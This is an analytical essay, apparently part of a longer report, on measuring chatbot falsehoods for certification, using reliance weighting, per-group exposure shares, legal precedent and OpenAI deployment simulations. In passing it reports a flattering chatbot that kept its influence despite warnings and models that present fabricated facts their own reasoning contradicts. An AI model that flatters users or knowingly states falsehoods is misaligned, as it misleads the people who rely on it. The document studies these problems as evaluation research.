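The best-known recent estimate of AI falsehoods at scale gives the number of wrong answers but not the number of users who received them. The New York Times asked Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI used for its own models. The Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, with Gemini 3. At more than 5 trillion searches a year, the Times reported, Google provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour.

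That total also depends on how many searches show an Overview. TechSpot gives more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Google handles five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, so at an error rate of one in ten, every search would have to show an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives up to 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. At an error rate of 9%, this implies an Overview on half of all searches. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) rightly cautions that such totals are hard to determine precisely.

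Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes". The company objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Webb, writing for Oumi, replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a fact-checked version that Google prefers. This largely answers the first objection but not the second, because the fact-checked version uses the same kind of question.

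The second objection, that the test questions were deliberately difficult, matters most for the hourly total. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI chose the SimpleQA questions partly because at least one AI model had got them wrong. An error rate on such questions can help compare two versions of a system, but multiplying it by the number of ordinary searches probably overstates the number of wrong answers to the question asked.

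The test could also miss falsehoods, because Oumi marked an Overview as correct if it answered the question, without checking whether its other facts were true. Oumi separately checked whether the cited sources supported each claim. They supported 67% of claims, and 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures are not falsehood rates either.

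The evidence also rests on fewer queries than the 4,326 searches cited in headlines. Webb reports results for 1,609 queries with Gemini 3, because Oumi analysed only Overviews whose citations it could trace to an exact passage. The comparison of both models on the same queries used only 158 queries, and accuracy rose from 89% to 94%.

Even a perfectly accurate hourly total of wrong answers is only an upper limit on the number of people who received one in that hour. Twenty-six million wrong answers could reach 26 million people once each or 2.6 million people ten times each. Adding up the hours of a day gives a less useful limit, because many of the same people search again.

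The total also doesn't separate consequential falsehoods from trivial ones. One error the Times described was an Overview that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when the museum had opened in 1986. Few people would do anything differently as a result. The total would also double if Google's traffic doubled and accuracy stayed the same. A more useful approach would be for Google to judge the Overviews that a sample of signed-in users saw in one week and publish how many of those users saw a consequential falsehood.

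### Groups that an average can hide

The share of users exposed to a falsehood can be low overall but very high for a minority. Suppose 1,000 people each get 20 responses in a month. The error rate is 0.5% for 950 of them and 8% for the other 50, who write in a language the system handles badly. About 10% of the majority and 81% of the minority see at least one falsehood. The share for all users is 13%, which obscures the minority's much higher exposure, and the pooled error rate of 0.9% obscures it even more.

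Misinformation studies that divided people into groups found large differences of this kind. In Grinberg and colleagues' Twitter data, 16.3% of people on the political right got at least 5% of their political links from fake news sources, compared with 2.5% of people on the left. Guess and colleagues found that among the 10% of Americans with the most conservative news diets, 84% visited an untrustworthy conservative site, and these sites supplied about 21% of the group's news.

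Budak and colleagues conclude that platforms should be held accountable for what happens in these tails, where consumption is highest and harm most likely. The case is at least as strong for chatbots, because a user with a rare disease or a less common language did not choose to get worse answers and may have fewer ways to check them.

A certificate can deal with this by reporting the user exposure share for each of several groups and setting a limit for the worst one. The certifier should choose the groups before seeing the results, since anyone who divides users in enough ways will find a group that did badly by chance. Language and subject are sensible first choices because they affect how difficult the questions are. Grouping users by how much they use the system would also have exposed the problem in the first example, where the pooled rate was 0.52% but the rate for light users was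 2%.

Like the session exposure share, the user exposure share does not count falsehoods after the first. Publishing the share of users in each group who encountered three or more falsehoods would show which groups encounter repeated errors.

### What share of an audience may be misled

US advertising law has long dealt with how many misled people are too many. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. This standard is close to the definition of a consequential falsehood. An advertisement can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

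Companies can also sue their competitors for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. If a claim is literally false, the company suing generally doesn't have to show how many people the claim fooled. If the claim is literally true but misleading, the company usually has to show, often with a survey, that the claim deceives a substantial share of the audience. The courts have no fixed threshold, but surveys in which 15% or 20% of people were misled have often been enough.

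The precedent supports counting people, and it shows that a legal system can use a share well below half. But a certifier can't adopt the 15% figure unchanged. That figure applies to the people in one advertisement's audience who took away a false belief, which is the last of the four steps from generation to belief. The user exposure share only measures display, and it combines many different falsehoods, each with its own audience.

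If the chatbot gave the wrong notice period to 1 user in 1,000 and all of those users believed it, the user exposure share for that falsehood would be 0.1%, even though it misled 100% of the users who saw it.

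## Whether claims that users rely on should count for more

If the tenant believes the chatbot about her notice period and posts her letter, she loses a month's rent, but if she looks up the clause in her lease first, she loses only a few minutes. *Reliance* means that a user believes or acts on a claim without checking it independently. None of the rates described so far accounts for reliance, so they count the chatbot's falsehood the same way in both cases.

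A certifier can include reliance by giving each claim a *reliance weight*, a number that makes the claim count for more the more users rely on it. The *reliance-weighted falsehood rate* is the sum of the weights on false claims divided by the sum of all the weights:

Σ w_i f_i / Σ w_i

Here w_i is the weight of claim i, and f_i is 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the share of claims that are false. If a claim gets a weight of 1 when users rely on it and 0 when they don't, it gives the share of relied-on claims that are false. A natural choice between these extremes is the probability that a user who sees the claim will rely on it. The numerator is then the expected number of falsehoods that users rely on.

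The tenant received 80 claims, one of which was false. Suppose a user in her position is certain to rely on eight of them, including the notice period, and has a 10% chance of relying on each of the other 72. If each claim is weighted by the chance that she relies on it, the weights add up to 15.2, so the weighted rate is 1 / 15.2, or 6.6%, compared with a plain rate of 1.25%. If the chatbot had been right about the notice period and wrong about the age of the building, the weighted rate would have been 0.1 / 15.2, or 0.7%.

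The session measure can also account for reliance. If 1% of responses contain a consequential falsehood and these errors are independent, 9.6% of ten-turn sessions contain at least one. If users rely on one in five of the false responses, only 2.0% of sessions contain a falsehood that the user relies on.

### Reliance and severity

Whether a user relies on a claim is separate from how severe the harm would be if she did and the claim was false. Someone who reads that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 will probably believe it, but an error of one year won't harm him. Someone who reads that she should take ten times the usual dose of a medicine could die if she did, but she may well ask a pharmacist first. The expected harm from a false claim is the probability that the user relies on it multiplied by the harm if she does.

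Many evaluations score severity alone. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes a study in which five chatbots each answered 50 health questions in February 2025. Half of the answers were "problematic", meaning they could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The study measured how bad it would be to follow the answers, but not how many people would follow them. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the 50% rate does not reflect everyday use.

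Other researchers weight claims by their importance to the answer. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), a language model scores each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them mention. These scores are easy to produce and may be a reasonable guess at reliance, since people presumably act on the main point of an answer more often than on its asides. But the notice period is equally central to the chatbot's answer whether or not the tenant checks it, so the scores miss that difference in reliance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), which also argues for weighting by importance, leaves open how to set the weights, but suggests that they would have to match users' preferences and might differ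 by topic.

### How weighting can reverse a ranking

Suppose users of two models rely on 20% of the claims they read and rely little on the other 80%. Model A is wrong on 2% of the claims with little reliance and 0.5% of the relied-on claims. Model B is wrong on 1% and 2% respectively. For every 1,000 claims, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among the 800 with little reliance | 16 | 8 |
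| False claims among the 200 relied-on | 1 | 4 |
| Plain falsehood rate | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Falsehood rate on relied-on claims | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Model B has the better plain rate, but its users rely on four times as many falsehoods as Model A's users do. This could happen if Model A's developer worked hardest on legal and medical questions while Model B's developer worked on general knowledge.

The last row gives the 800 claims no weight, which is extreme. If each of them gets half the weight of a relied-on claim, B still wins, with 1.3% to A's 1.5%. If each gets a tenth of the weight, A wins, with 0.9% to B's 1.7%. The models tie at 1.4% when the weight is 0.375, so A wins whenever a relied-on claim counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as one of the others. To choose between these two models, a certifier only needs enough evidence to tell whether the true ratio is above or below about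 2.7.

Severity can reverse the ranking again. Suppose users act on a tenth of the 800 claims and on all of the 200, but acting on a falsehood costs £1,000 among the 800 and £100 among the 200. The expected loss per 1,000 claims is then £1,700 with model A and £1,200 with model B, so B is the better choice. Something like this could happen if people take more care over claims that look dangerous.

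### The case for weighting

The argument for using reliance weights in a certificate has three premises:

1. Falsehoods do harm mainly through reliance.
2. A certificate should track harm.
3. Certifiers can measure reliance well enough to use it.

The well-known cases of harm fit the claim that falsehoods do harm when users rely on them. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* recounts the case of a ChatGPT user who followed advice on cutting down on salt and was hospitalized with bromism, or bromide poisoning. He would have been fine if he had dismissed the advice. Harms that don't come through reliance are mostly smaller, such as the time people spend checking answers. A larger problem for the claim is that a user who checks a falsehood may still end up believing it, because her check was poor or her source had the same mistake. By definition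 she did not rely on the chatbot, but the falsehood still misled her.

The premise that a certificate should track harm is easier to dispute. A plain rate depends on the system and the questions it is given, but a weighted rate also depends on the people who read the answers. If two law firms use the same chatbot and the staff of one check everything it tells them, the chatbot will have a lower count of relied-on falsehoods at that firm, though it is no more truthful there. A buyer who knows her own staff might prefer plain rates for each subject, so that she can apply her own weights.

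Using a plain rate is also a choice of weights, since it gives every claim a weight of 1, including padding that nobody reads. If model B added 1,000 obvious truths to every 1,000 claims, its plain rate would halve to 0.6%, while its rate on relied-on claims would stay at 2%. Evans and colleagues worried about this kind of dilution, which reliance weights partly fix.

Weights also avoid much of the work that discouraged Evans and colleagues from using a harm standard, since the certifier needs only an average for each kind of claim and doesn't have to find out what happened to a particular user. However, a certificate meant to track harm should weight claims by severity as well as reliance. The filter for consequential falsehoods accounts for severity only crudely, because it treats losing a deposit the same as losing a kidney.

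### Reasonable reliance in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Some legal claims already depend on reliance. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

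The tribunal treated this as a case of *negligent misrepresentation*, for which Moffatt had to show that

- Air Canada owed a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement; and
- the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot's answer had linked to. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, and found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The tickets had cost C$1,630.36 and would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced rate, so the damages were the difference, C$650.88.

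The list of elements separates reliance from loss, and a certifier should do the same. Moffatt's claim would have failed if Moffatt had ignored the false statement or had relied on it without losing anything.

The legal case differs from a falsehood rate in other ways. The law considers whether reliance was reasonable, while a weight based on behaviour counts foolish reliance too. A certifier could leave foolish reliance out, but careless users are still harmed, and they may be the ones who most need a safe system. The tribunal also had to establish only what one person did, and it had a screenshot, emails and the ticket prices as evidence. Moffatt would have won however many other customers the chatbot had misled or answered correctly. A rate weighted by reliance requires an estimate of reliance for every claim, including the great majority that never lead to a dispute.

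The case also shows how easily someone could misread evidence that a user checked a claim. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt phoned an Air Canada representative to find out how large the discount might be. The chatbot's false claim was about applying for the discount after travel, and there was no evidence that the representative said anything about that. A researcher looking at a record of that day might still take the call for a check on the chatbot.

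### What studies of checking measure

Whether certifiers can measure reliance well enough depends on what they can observe. Nobody can see belief directly, so every study uses a proxy.

One proxy for reliance is agreement with the system. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from someone who can't tell them apart. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information about their mistakes that the explanations did not convey.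 Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and 82% of them matched. Some participants may have known the answer already rather than trusted the model, but the questions were hard enough for non-experts that trust probably explains most of the agreement. The experiment was also far from normal use, because participants judged each answer from the explanation and their own knowledge and had nothing at stake in being right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old.

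Another proxy is whether people consult other sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two people visited a source other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

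Whether people in the study looked elsewhere after seeing the chatbot's answer depended on the person, especially on how much they trusted chatbots in general. Neither the question nor whether the answer was right made a detectable difference. This suggests that reliance varies more between users than between claims, which is a problem for a certifier who wants to weight kinds of claims. But all six questions were trivia, such as which animal has killed the most people. People may well be more careful with questions about a lease or a medical symptom, which the study couldn't show.

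Yazan and colleagues also found that when the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more pages were not detectably more likely to end up with the right answer. The study probably understates how much checking helps, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's false answer. Even so, a certifier shouldn't assume that opening another page protects a user from a false answer. Real users also probably check less than these participants, who had a "Web Search" button and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

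*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) adds that whether users check an answer depends on more than whether they trust it. A user might believe an answer but check it out of habit or because her job requires it, and another might doubt an answer but not check it because she is in a hurry.

A better approach is to plant a falsehood and see whether it turns up in people's work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They put plausible errors into the chatbot's answers and measured how far those errors affected what people submitted. This comes closest to measuring reliance as acting on a claim, although it misses errors that people came to believe but left out of their submissions.

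Recordings of clicks and keystrokes showed that people who relied heavily on the chatbot, letting many of its errors through, tended to copy and paste large blocks of text and keep going back to its answers. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Some heavy reliers hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but still accepted the false answer, so a certifier who treated every challenge in a chat log as a successful check would underestimate reliance. The participants came from two universities and worked to time limits that made it hard to finish without the chatbot, so how much they relied on it is weak evidence about reliance in other settings.

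Chat logs provide large samples of real use. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a language model to classify 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026 for eleven user behaviours, including checking facts. About 12% of the conversations produced an *artifact*, such as a document, code or an app. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in these conversations than in the others, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

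If a finished-looking document makes people less critical, claims in documents should get more weight than claims in conversation. But Anthropic gives other possible explanations, including that people may test artifacts outside the chat, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Chat logs don't record these tests, or a user silently comparing an answer with what she already knows. The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out people who ask one question, read the answer and leave. Those users might rely on the answer most, or they might check it elsewhere.

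The same limits apply to Biswas and Lin's count of the answers that users questioned or disputed. (Errors that users report have a related problem, since they over-represent the errors that users noticed.)

Clicks on sources are easy to count but are even weaker evidence of reliance. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

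In Pew's data, people checked a summary by clicking straight through to its listed sources in at most about 1% of visits, since some of those who clicked may have wanted to read more rather than to check. People did not necessarily rely on the other 99% of summaries, because some will not have read them, and others will have read them without believing them or continued to another search. Searches with summaries also differed from those without, because Google showed summaries more often for long queries and questions.

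All of these proxies concern how people treat the system's claims, but the outcome that matters may be what people decide. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom used one of three language models while others were in a control group. According to a summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since updated), the models did well on their own, but the people using them were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. They gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the models' suggestions.

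A reliance-weighted rate would count falsehoods that people rely on, but it wouldn't penalize a system when users ignore its good advice or when a true answer to a badly described problem causes harm. Users' final decisions reflect both problems, but many things besides the system's claims affect those decisions, so turning them into weights for individual claims would require a further experiment.

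The studies don't support assigning a reliance weight to every claim in a live chat log, but they suggest a cruder method that could work. A certifier could recruit users, give them realistic tasks in several subjects, plant falsehoods, and record how often each one reaches the final letter, plan or report. If 40 of 50 people put a wrong notice period into their letter, its weight would be 0.8. If 5 of 50 repeated a wrong date for the building, its weight would be 0.1. The first weight is 8 times the second, well above the ratio of 2.7 at which model A overtakes model B, so even a fairly rough measurement would settle the ranking. Because users vary so much, the certifier would have to recruit people who resemble the system's real users.

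### Weights for true and false claims

A certifier who runs such a study has to decide whether to weight a false claim by the average for claims of its kind or by how people treated that particular claim, and the two methods can give very different results.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave medical advice. On average, 75% of participants agreed that the advice was accurate in the ten exchanges the researchers had classified as accurate (range 62% to 87%), and 23% agreed in the five classified as inaccurate (range 11% to 36%). These participants were much better at spotting errors than those in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. One reason may be that the survey asked about accuracy each time, which would make people suspicious. They also judged advice about common complaints such as heartburn,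 while many of the questions Steyvers and colleagues used required specialist knowledge.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's medical answers are false, and people believe 75% of the true ones and 23% of the false ones. If every answer has the same weight, the false rate is 10%. If each answer's weight is the share of people who believed it, the false rate is 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.675), or 3.3%.

The lower figure is closer to the harm, because people who spot a bad answer are unlikely to follow it. It also scores a system with convincing errors worse than one with obvious errors, which seems right. But it requires enough false claims of each kind to measure how people treat them, and a good system makes few. Average weights need far less data and are safer where users can't tell true claims from false ones, as seems to happen with difficult questions.

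### When reliance changes

Reliance isn't a fixed property of users. A certificate exists partly to tell people that they can trust a system, so it could raise the reliance that the weights are meant to measure. Suppose that, after model A earns its certificate, users rely on 40% of its claims instead of 20%. What happens next depends on how accurate the model is on the claims that people have newly begun to rely on:

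| Per 1,000 claims from model A | Before | After, if 0.5% of the newly relied-on claims are false | After, if 2% of them are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied-on claims | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Relied-on falsehoods | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Falsehood rate on relied-on claims | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Plain falsehood rate | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

In the middle column, the falsehood rate for relied-on claims stays at 0.5% and the plain rate improves, but users rely on twice as many falsehoods. Both rates hide this increase because they divide by a number of claims. A certificate with a reliance-weighted rate must therefore also give a count, such as the number of relied-on falsehoods per 1,000 claims.

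In the last column, the model is the same, but people have extended their trust from subjects where it is good to subjects where it is worse, and the number of falsehoods they rely on has risen fivefold.

The evidence that certificates raise reliance is mixed. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance with one of four advisers: an automated adviser with no stated guarantee, one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, one with a mathematical proof that it took their preferences into account, or a certified human adviser. The type of guarantee had almost no effect on how much people trusted the adviser or how much they invested. Learning that an investment had succeeded or failed affected their trust far more.

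Tausch and colleagues also review earlier studies. Seals on shopping websites sometimes increased trust, but a 2024 experiment with certification labels for AI found no effect. A test that uses an imaginary inheritance is weak, and results for a label about bias may not hold for a label about truthfulness. Certification may have a larger effect through organisations. If a hospital requires a certificate before staff can use a chatbot, the certificate increases reliance on the chatbot even if no nurse ever looks at it.

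Good performance could also raise reliance. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* suggests that people might stop checking facts if AI systems become accurate often enough. This is only a prediction, but if the error rate halved while the share of claims that people rely on doubled, the number of relied-on falsehoods would stay the same.

More reliance can also be good. When people rely on more of model A's claims, they also act on more true ones, and the participants in Bean and colleagues' study might have done better if they had taken more of the models' advice. Somebody has to weigh the count of relied-on falsehoods against those benefits, which a falsehood certificate doesn't measure.

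### Disclaimers

If users' reliance can rise without any change in accuracy, a developer can also try to lower it, most obviously with a disclaimer such as "This chatbot can make mistakes".

A disclaimer that lowers reliance on every claim by the same proportion reduces the count of relied-on falsehoods but not the weighted rate, because the top and bottom of the fraction both shrink by that proportion. But a disclaimer that lowers reliance on only some claims can change the rate, even if the model makes the same errors. Suppose that of model B's 200 relied-on claims, 100 are legal, with three false, and 100 are on other subjects, with one false. Halving reliance on the legal claims alone lowers the weighted rate on these 200 claims from 4 / 200, or 2%, to 2.5 / 150, or 1.7%.

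If the disclaimer leads people to check their legal answers, the lower figure is fair, because fewer of them will get hurt. But the disclaimer may change what people say about the system without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three warnings of increasing severity. The two more explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity, by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did not lower its influence.

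A certifier who took weights from a survey about trust would have given that chatbot credit for its warnings, even though the warnings had not made people less open to its influence. The chatbot gave personal advice, where there may be no fact to look up, so a warning might work better with factual claims. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, however, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion about medical advice. This is weak evidence either way, because the researchers did not vary the disclaimers independently of the advice's accuracy and tone.

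The objection is serious for weights based on attitudes, or for weights that each developer measures on its own product. It is much weaker if the certifier measures behaviour and uses one set of weights for every system it tests. Claims about notice periods would then have the same weight whichever chatbot made them and whatever warning appeared underneath. However, developers would get no credit for warnings that work.

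### People who check and people who never saw the chat

Weighting claims by reliance makes falsehoods told to careful users count for less. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 participants (41%) consulted other sources on every question. If a certifier treated each consultation as a successful check and gave zero weight to the claims these users received, a chatbot could tell them only falsehoods without affecting its score.

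Giving less weight to claims that users check is unfair to those users, who spend time checking so that falsehoods don't hurt them. It's also a problem for groups that the system serves badly. In the earlier example, the 5% of users who wrote in a language the system handled badly raised the pooled error rate from 0.5% to 0.9%. If those errors lead them to check everything, their weight drops to zero and the weighted rate falls back to 0.5%.

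One response is to set a minimum weight, for example 0.2, to reflect the effort of checking. The certifier would have to defend the size of that minimum, which is a value judgement. A simpler response is to also publish an unweighted measure, such as the user exposure share, which counts a careful user once she is shown a falsehood, even if she doesn't rely on it.

The last objection is that falsehoods spread beyond the person who asked. Suppose the tenant posts the chatbot's answer about notice periods in her building's group chat, and ten neighbours believe it. If the claim is weighted by the probability that she relies on it, its weight can't exceed 1, even though eleven people have relied on it. Axios mentions a more public example, in which The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. All readers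 of a book may rely on an invention in it, including those who have never used a chatbot.

The certifier could in principle weight each claim by the number of people expected to rely on it, so the tenant's wrong notice period would count as 11. In practice, nobody can trace where each answer goes after the user copies it from the chat. The certifier could instead give extra weight to requests for material plainly meant for an audience, such as articles, lesson plans and public notices. This would separate a press release from a private question, but the certifier would still have to guess how many people will read the press release and how many will believe it.

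## Estimating session and user rates from a sample

After choosing a measure, a certifier needs conversations to apply it to. These come from four main sources, which can't all be used to answer the same question.

| Source | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | The per-response falsehood rate and session exposure share of a released system, and the user exposure share if the logs link each person's sessions | Systems that are not yet released |
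| Scripted conversations, with every user message fixed in advance | The share of those conversations in which a system states a consequential falsehood | How real users would react to the answers |
| Simulated users, usually played by a language model | The session exposure share in conversations with that simulator | The ways in which real users differ from it |
| Past conversations whose last response a new system regenerates | The new system's per-response rate on histories that an older system helped to write | The new system's session and user exposure shares |

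Only logs show what real users encountered, but they don't exist until after release, so they can't support a certificate that a buyer wants before then. They also leave out facts from outside the chat that the judge would need, such as the terms of a lease that a tenant described but never uploaded.

Scripted conversations put the same questions to every system, which makes comparisons fair. They work less well when a system does something that the scriptwriter didn't expect. If the chatbot asks the tenant for a copy of her lease, the next scripted message won't address the request.

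A simulated user can respond to that request but may not behave like a real one. The simulated customers in *Screen Before You Serve*, for example, were unrealistically wordy. A certifier can check a simulator by running it against a system already in use and comparing the results with logged sessions. If 12% of the simulated sessions contain a consequential falsehood, compared with 6% of the logged ones, the simulator doubles the rate. The certifier could then halve the simulated rate for a new system, assuming the simulator inflates the rate equally for both systems.

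### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Developers can also reuse old conversations to test a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes one such *deployment simulation*. OpenAI sampled uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last response from each, and had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a replacement. An automated judge labelled the replacements for disallowed content. OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

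To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 regenerate responses in its own conversations and compared the resulting rates with those in real GPT-5.5 traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 12 or 8. This is encouraging, but it tests only how well the simulation reproduces a model already in use. A forecast for a new model can also be wrong if people use that model differently.

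Those results cover disallowed content, not falsehoods. OpenAI ran a separate simulation for deceptive behaviour, including "fabricated facts" and concealed uncertainty, with a median error of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, sets out the method and defines a fabricated fact as information the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. A wrong answer about the tenant's notice period would therefore not count if the model's reasoning contained the same error.

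The forecast for fabricated facts was also poor. Williams and colleagues predicted 127 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and later observed 322. They would have come closer by assuming no change from GPT-5.2, which had 268. OpenAI says its judge for this category is known to be less precise.

The method did better at predicting the direction of change for disallowed content. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, predicted it correctly in 7.

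A certifier could use the same method with a judge of consequential falsehoods, even without access to a developer's logs. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so a newer public collection might give more accurate forecasts.

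### Why one regenerated response cannot give a session rate

A deployment simulation with a falsehood judge would estimate how often the new model's next response is false. If 1% of regenerated responses in ten-turn sessions are false, and the same rate holds at every turn, the session exposure share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The simulation can't narrow this range because it regenerates only one response per session, which doesn't show whether the new model's errors fall in the same sessions.

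Regenerating all ten responses would show more about clustering, but each new response would still follow the old model's earlier ones. Suppose GPT-5.5 told the tenant at turn 3 that her notice period was one month, and she then asked when to book a van for that date. GPT-5.6 Sol might have given the right period, so she would have asked a different question at turn 4. Instead, it has to answer a question based on GPT-5.5's mistake. If it accepts the mistake, the judge counts an error that might never have occurred in a real session with the new model. The real session might also have been shorter or longer.

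Williams and colleagues describe their method as a "single-turn approximation" that may miss how the user and the model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, they found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But they were estimating rates per turn, so the finding doesn't show that a certifier could ignore later turns when estimating a session rate.

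*TRACE* (2026), which studies unsafe responses in long conversations, uses the same bound as the Bonferroni correction: the chance of at least one failure in a session can't exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. If 8.6 in 100,000 responses were harassing at each turn of a ten-turn session, at most 86 in 100,000 such sessions would contain harassment. But the bound holds only if each turn's rate is averaged over conversation histories that the model itself helped to produce. A deployment simulation uses histories from a different model, so even the upper bound is only approximate.

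A certifier could avoid the problem of inherited mistakes by regenerating responses only at points in old conversations where everything the old model had said so far was true. The error rate at each turn would then approximate the new model's first-error chance, which the certifier could use to calculate the session exposure share. This method still assumes that the old model's error-free conversations resemble the new model's, which is doubtful if the two models tend to make errors on different subjects.

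### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test for factual errors. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and had newer models respond. It measured how often a response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

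OpenAI expects the error rates in this test to be much higher than in ordinary use and says readers should not interpret them as production rates. A conversation enters the test only if an earlier model made a mistake, which favours hard questions, and the user noticed and reported it.

Relying on errors that users notice can badly distort the results. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 errors, of which 800 are convincing and 200 are obvious. If users flag 0.5% of the convincing errors and 10% of the obvious ones, the test set contains 4 convincing errors and 20 obvious ones. A new model that fixed every obvious error and no convincing ones would remove 83% of the flagged errors but only 20% of all errors. The error about the tenant's notice period would probably remain, since she had no reason to doubt it.

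Selection also biases comparisons between models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of questions, but their mistakes are unrelated. On questions chosen because the older model got them wrong, the newer model will still be wrong only 5% of the time. The older model will be wrong much more often, though not necessarily every time, since some of its original mistakes were due to chance and won't recur when it answers again. The newer model will therefore look far better, even though the two are equally accurate overall.

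This may help explain why, in the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. A model with different weaknesses would show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have learned to avoid those particular mistakes, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

The results of this test still depend on the unit counted. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

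For Astra, OpenAI also ran longer conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which simulated users reacted to what the model wrote. The judge checked every message from the model, and OpenAI reported the share that were safe. In the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 85.6% on the self-harm set, which was deliberately difficult. As with HalluHard, OpenAI could group its existing verdicts by conversation to get the share of conversations with an unsafe message.

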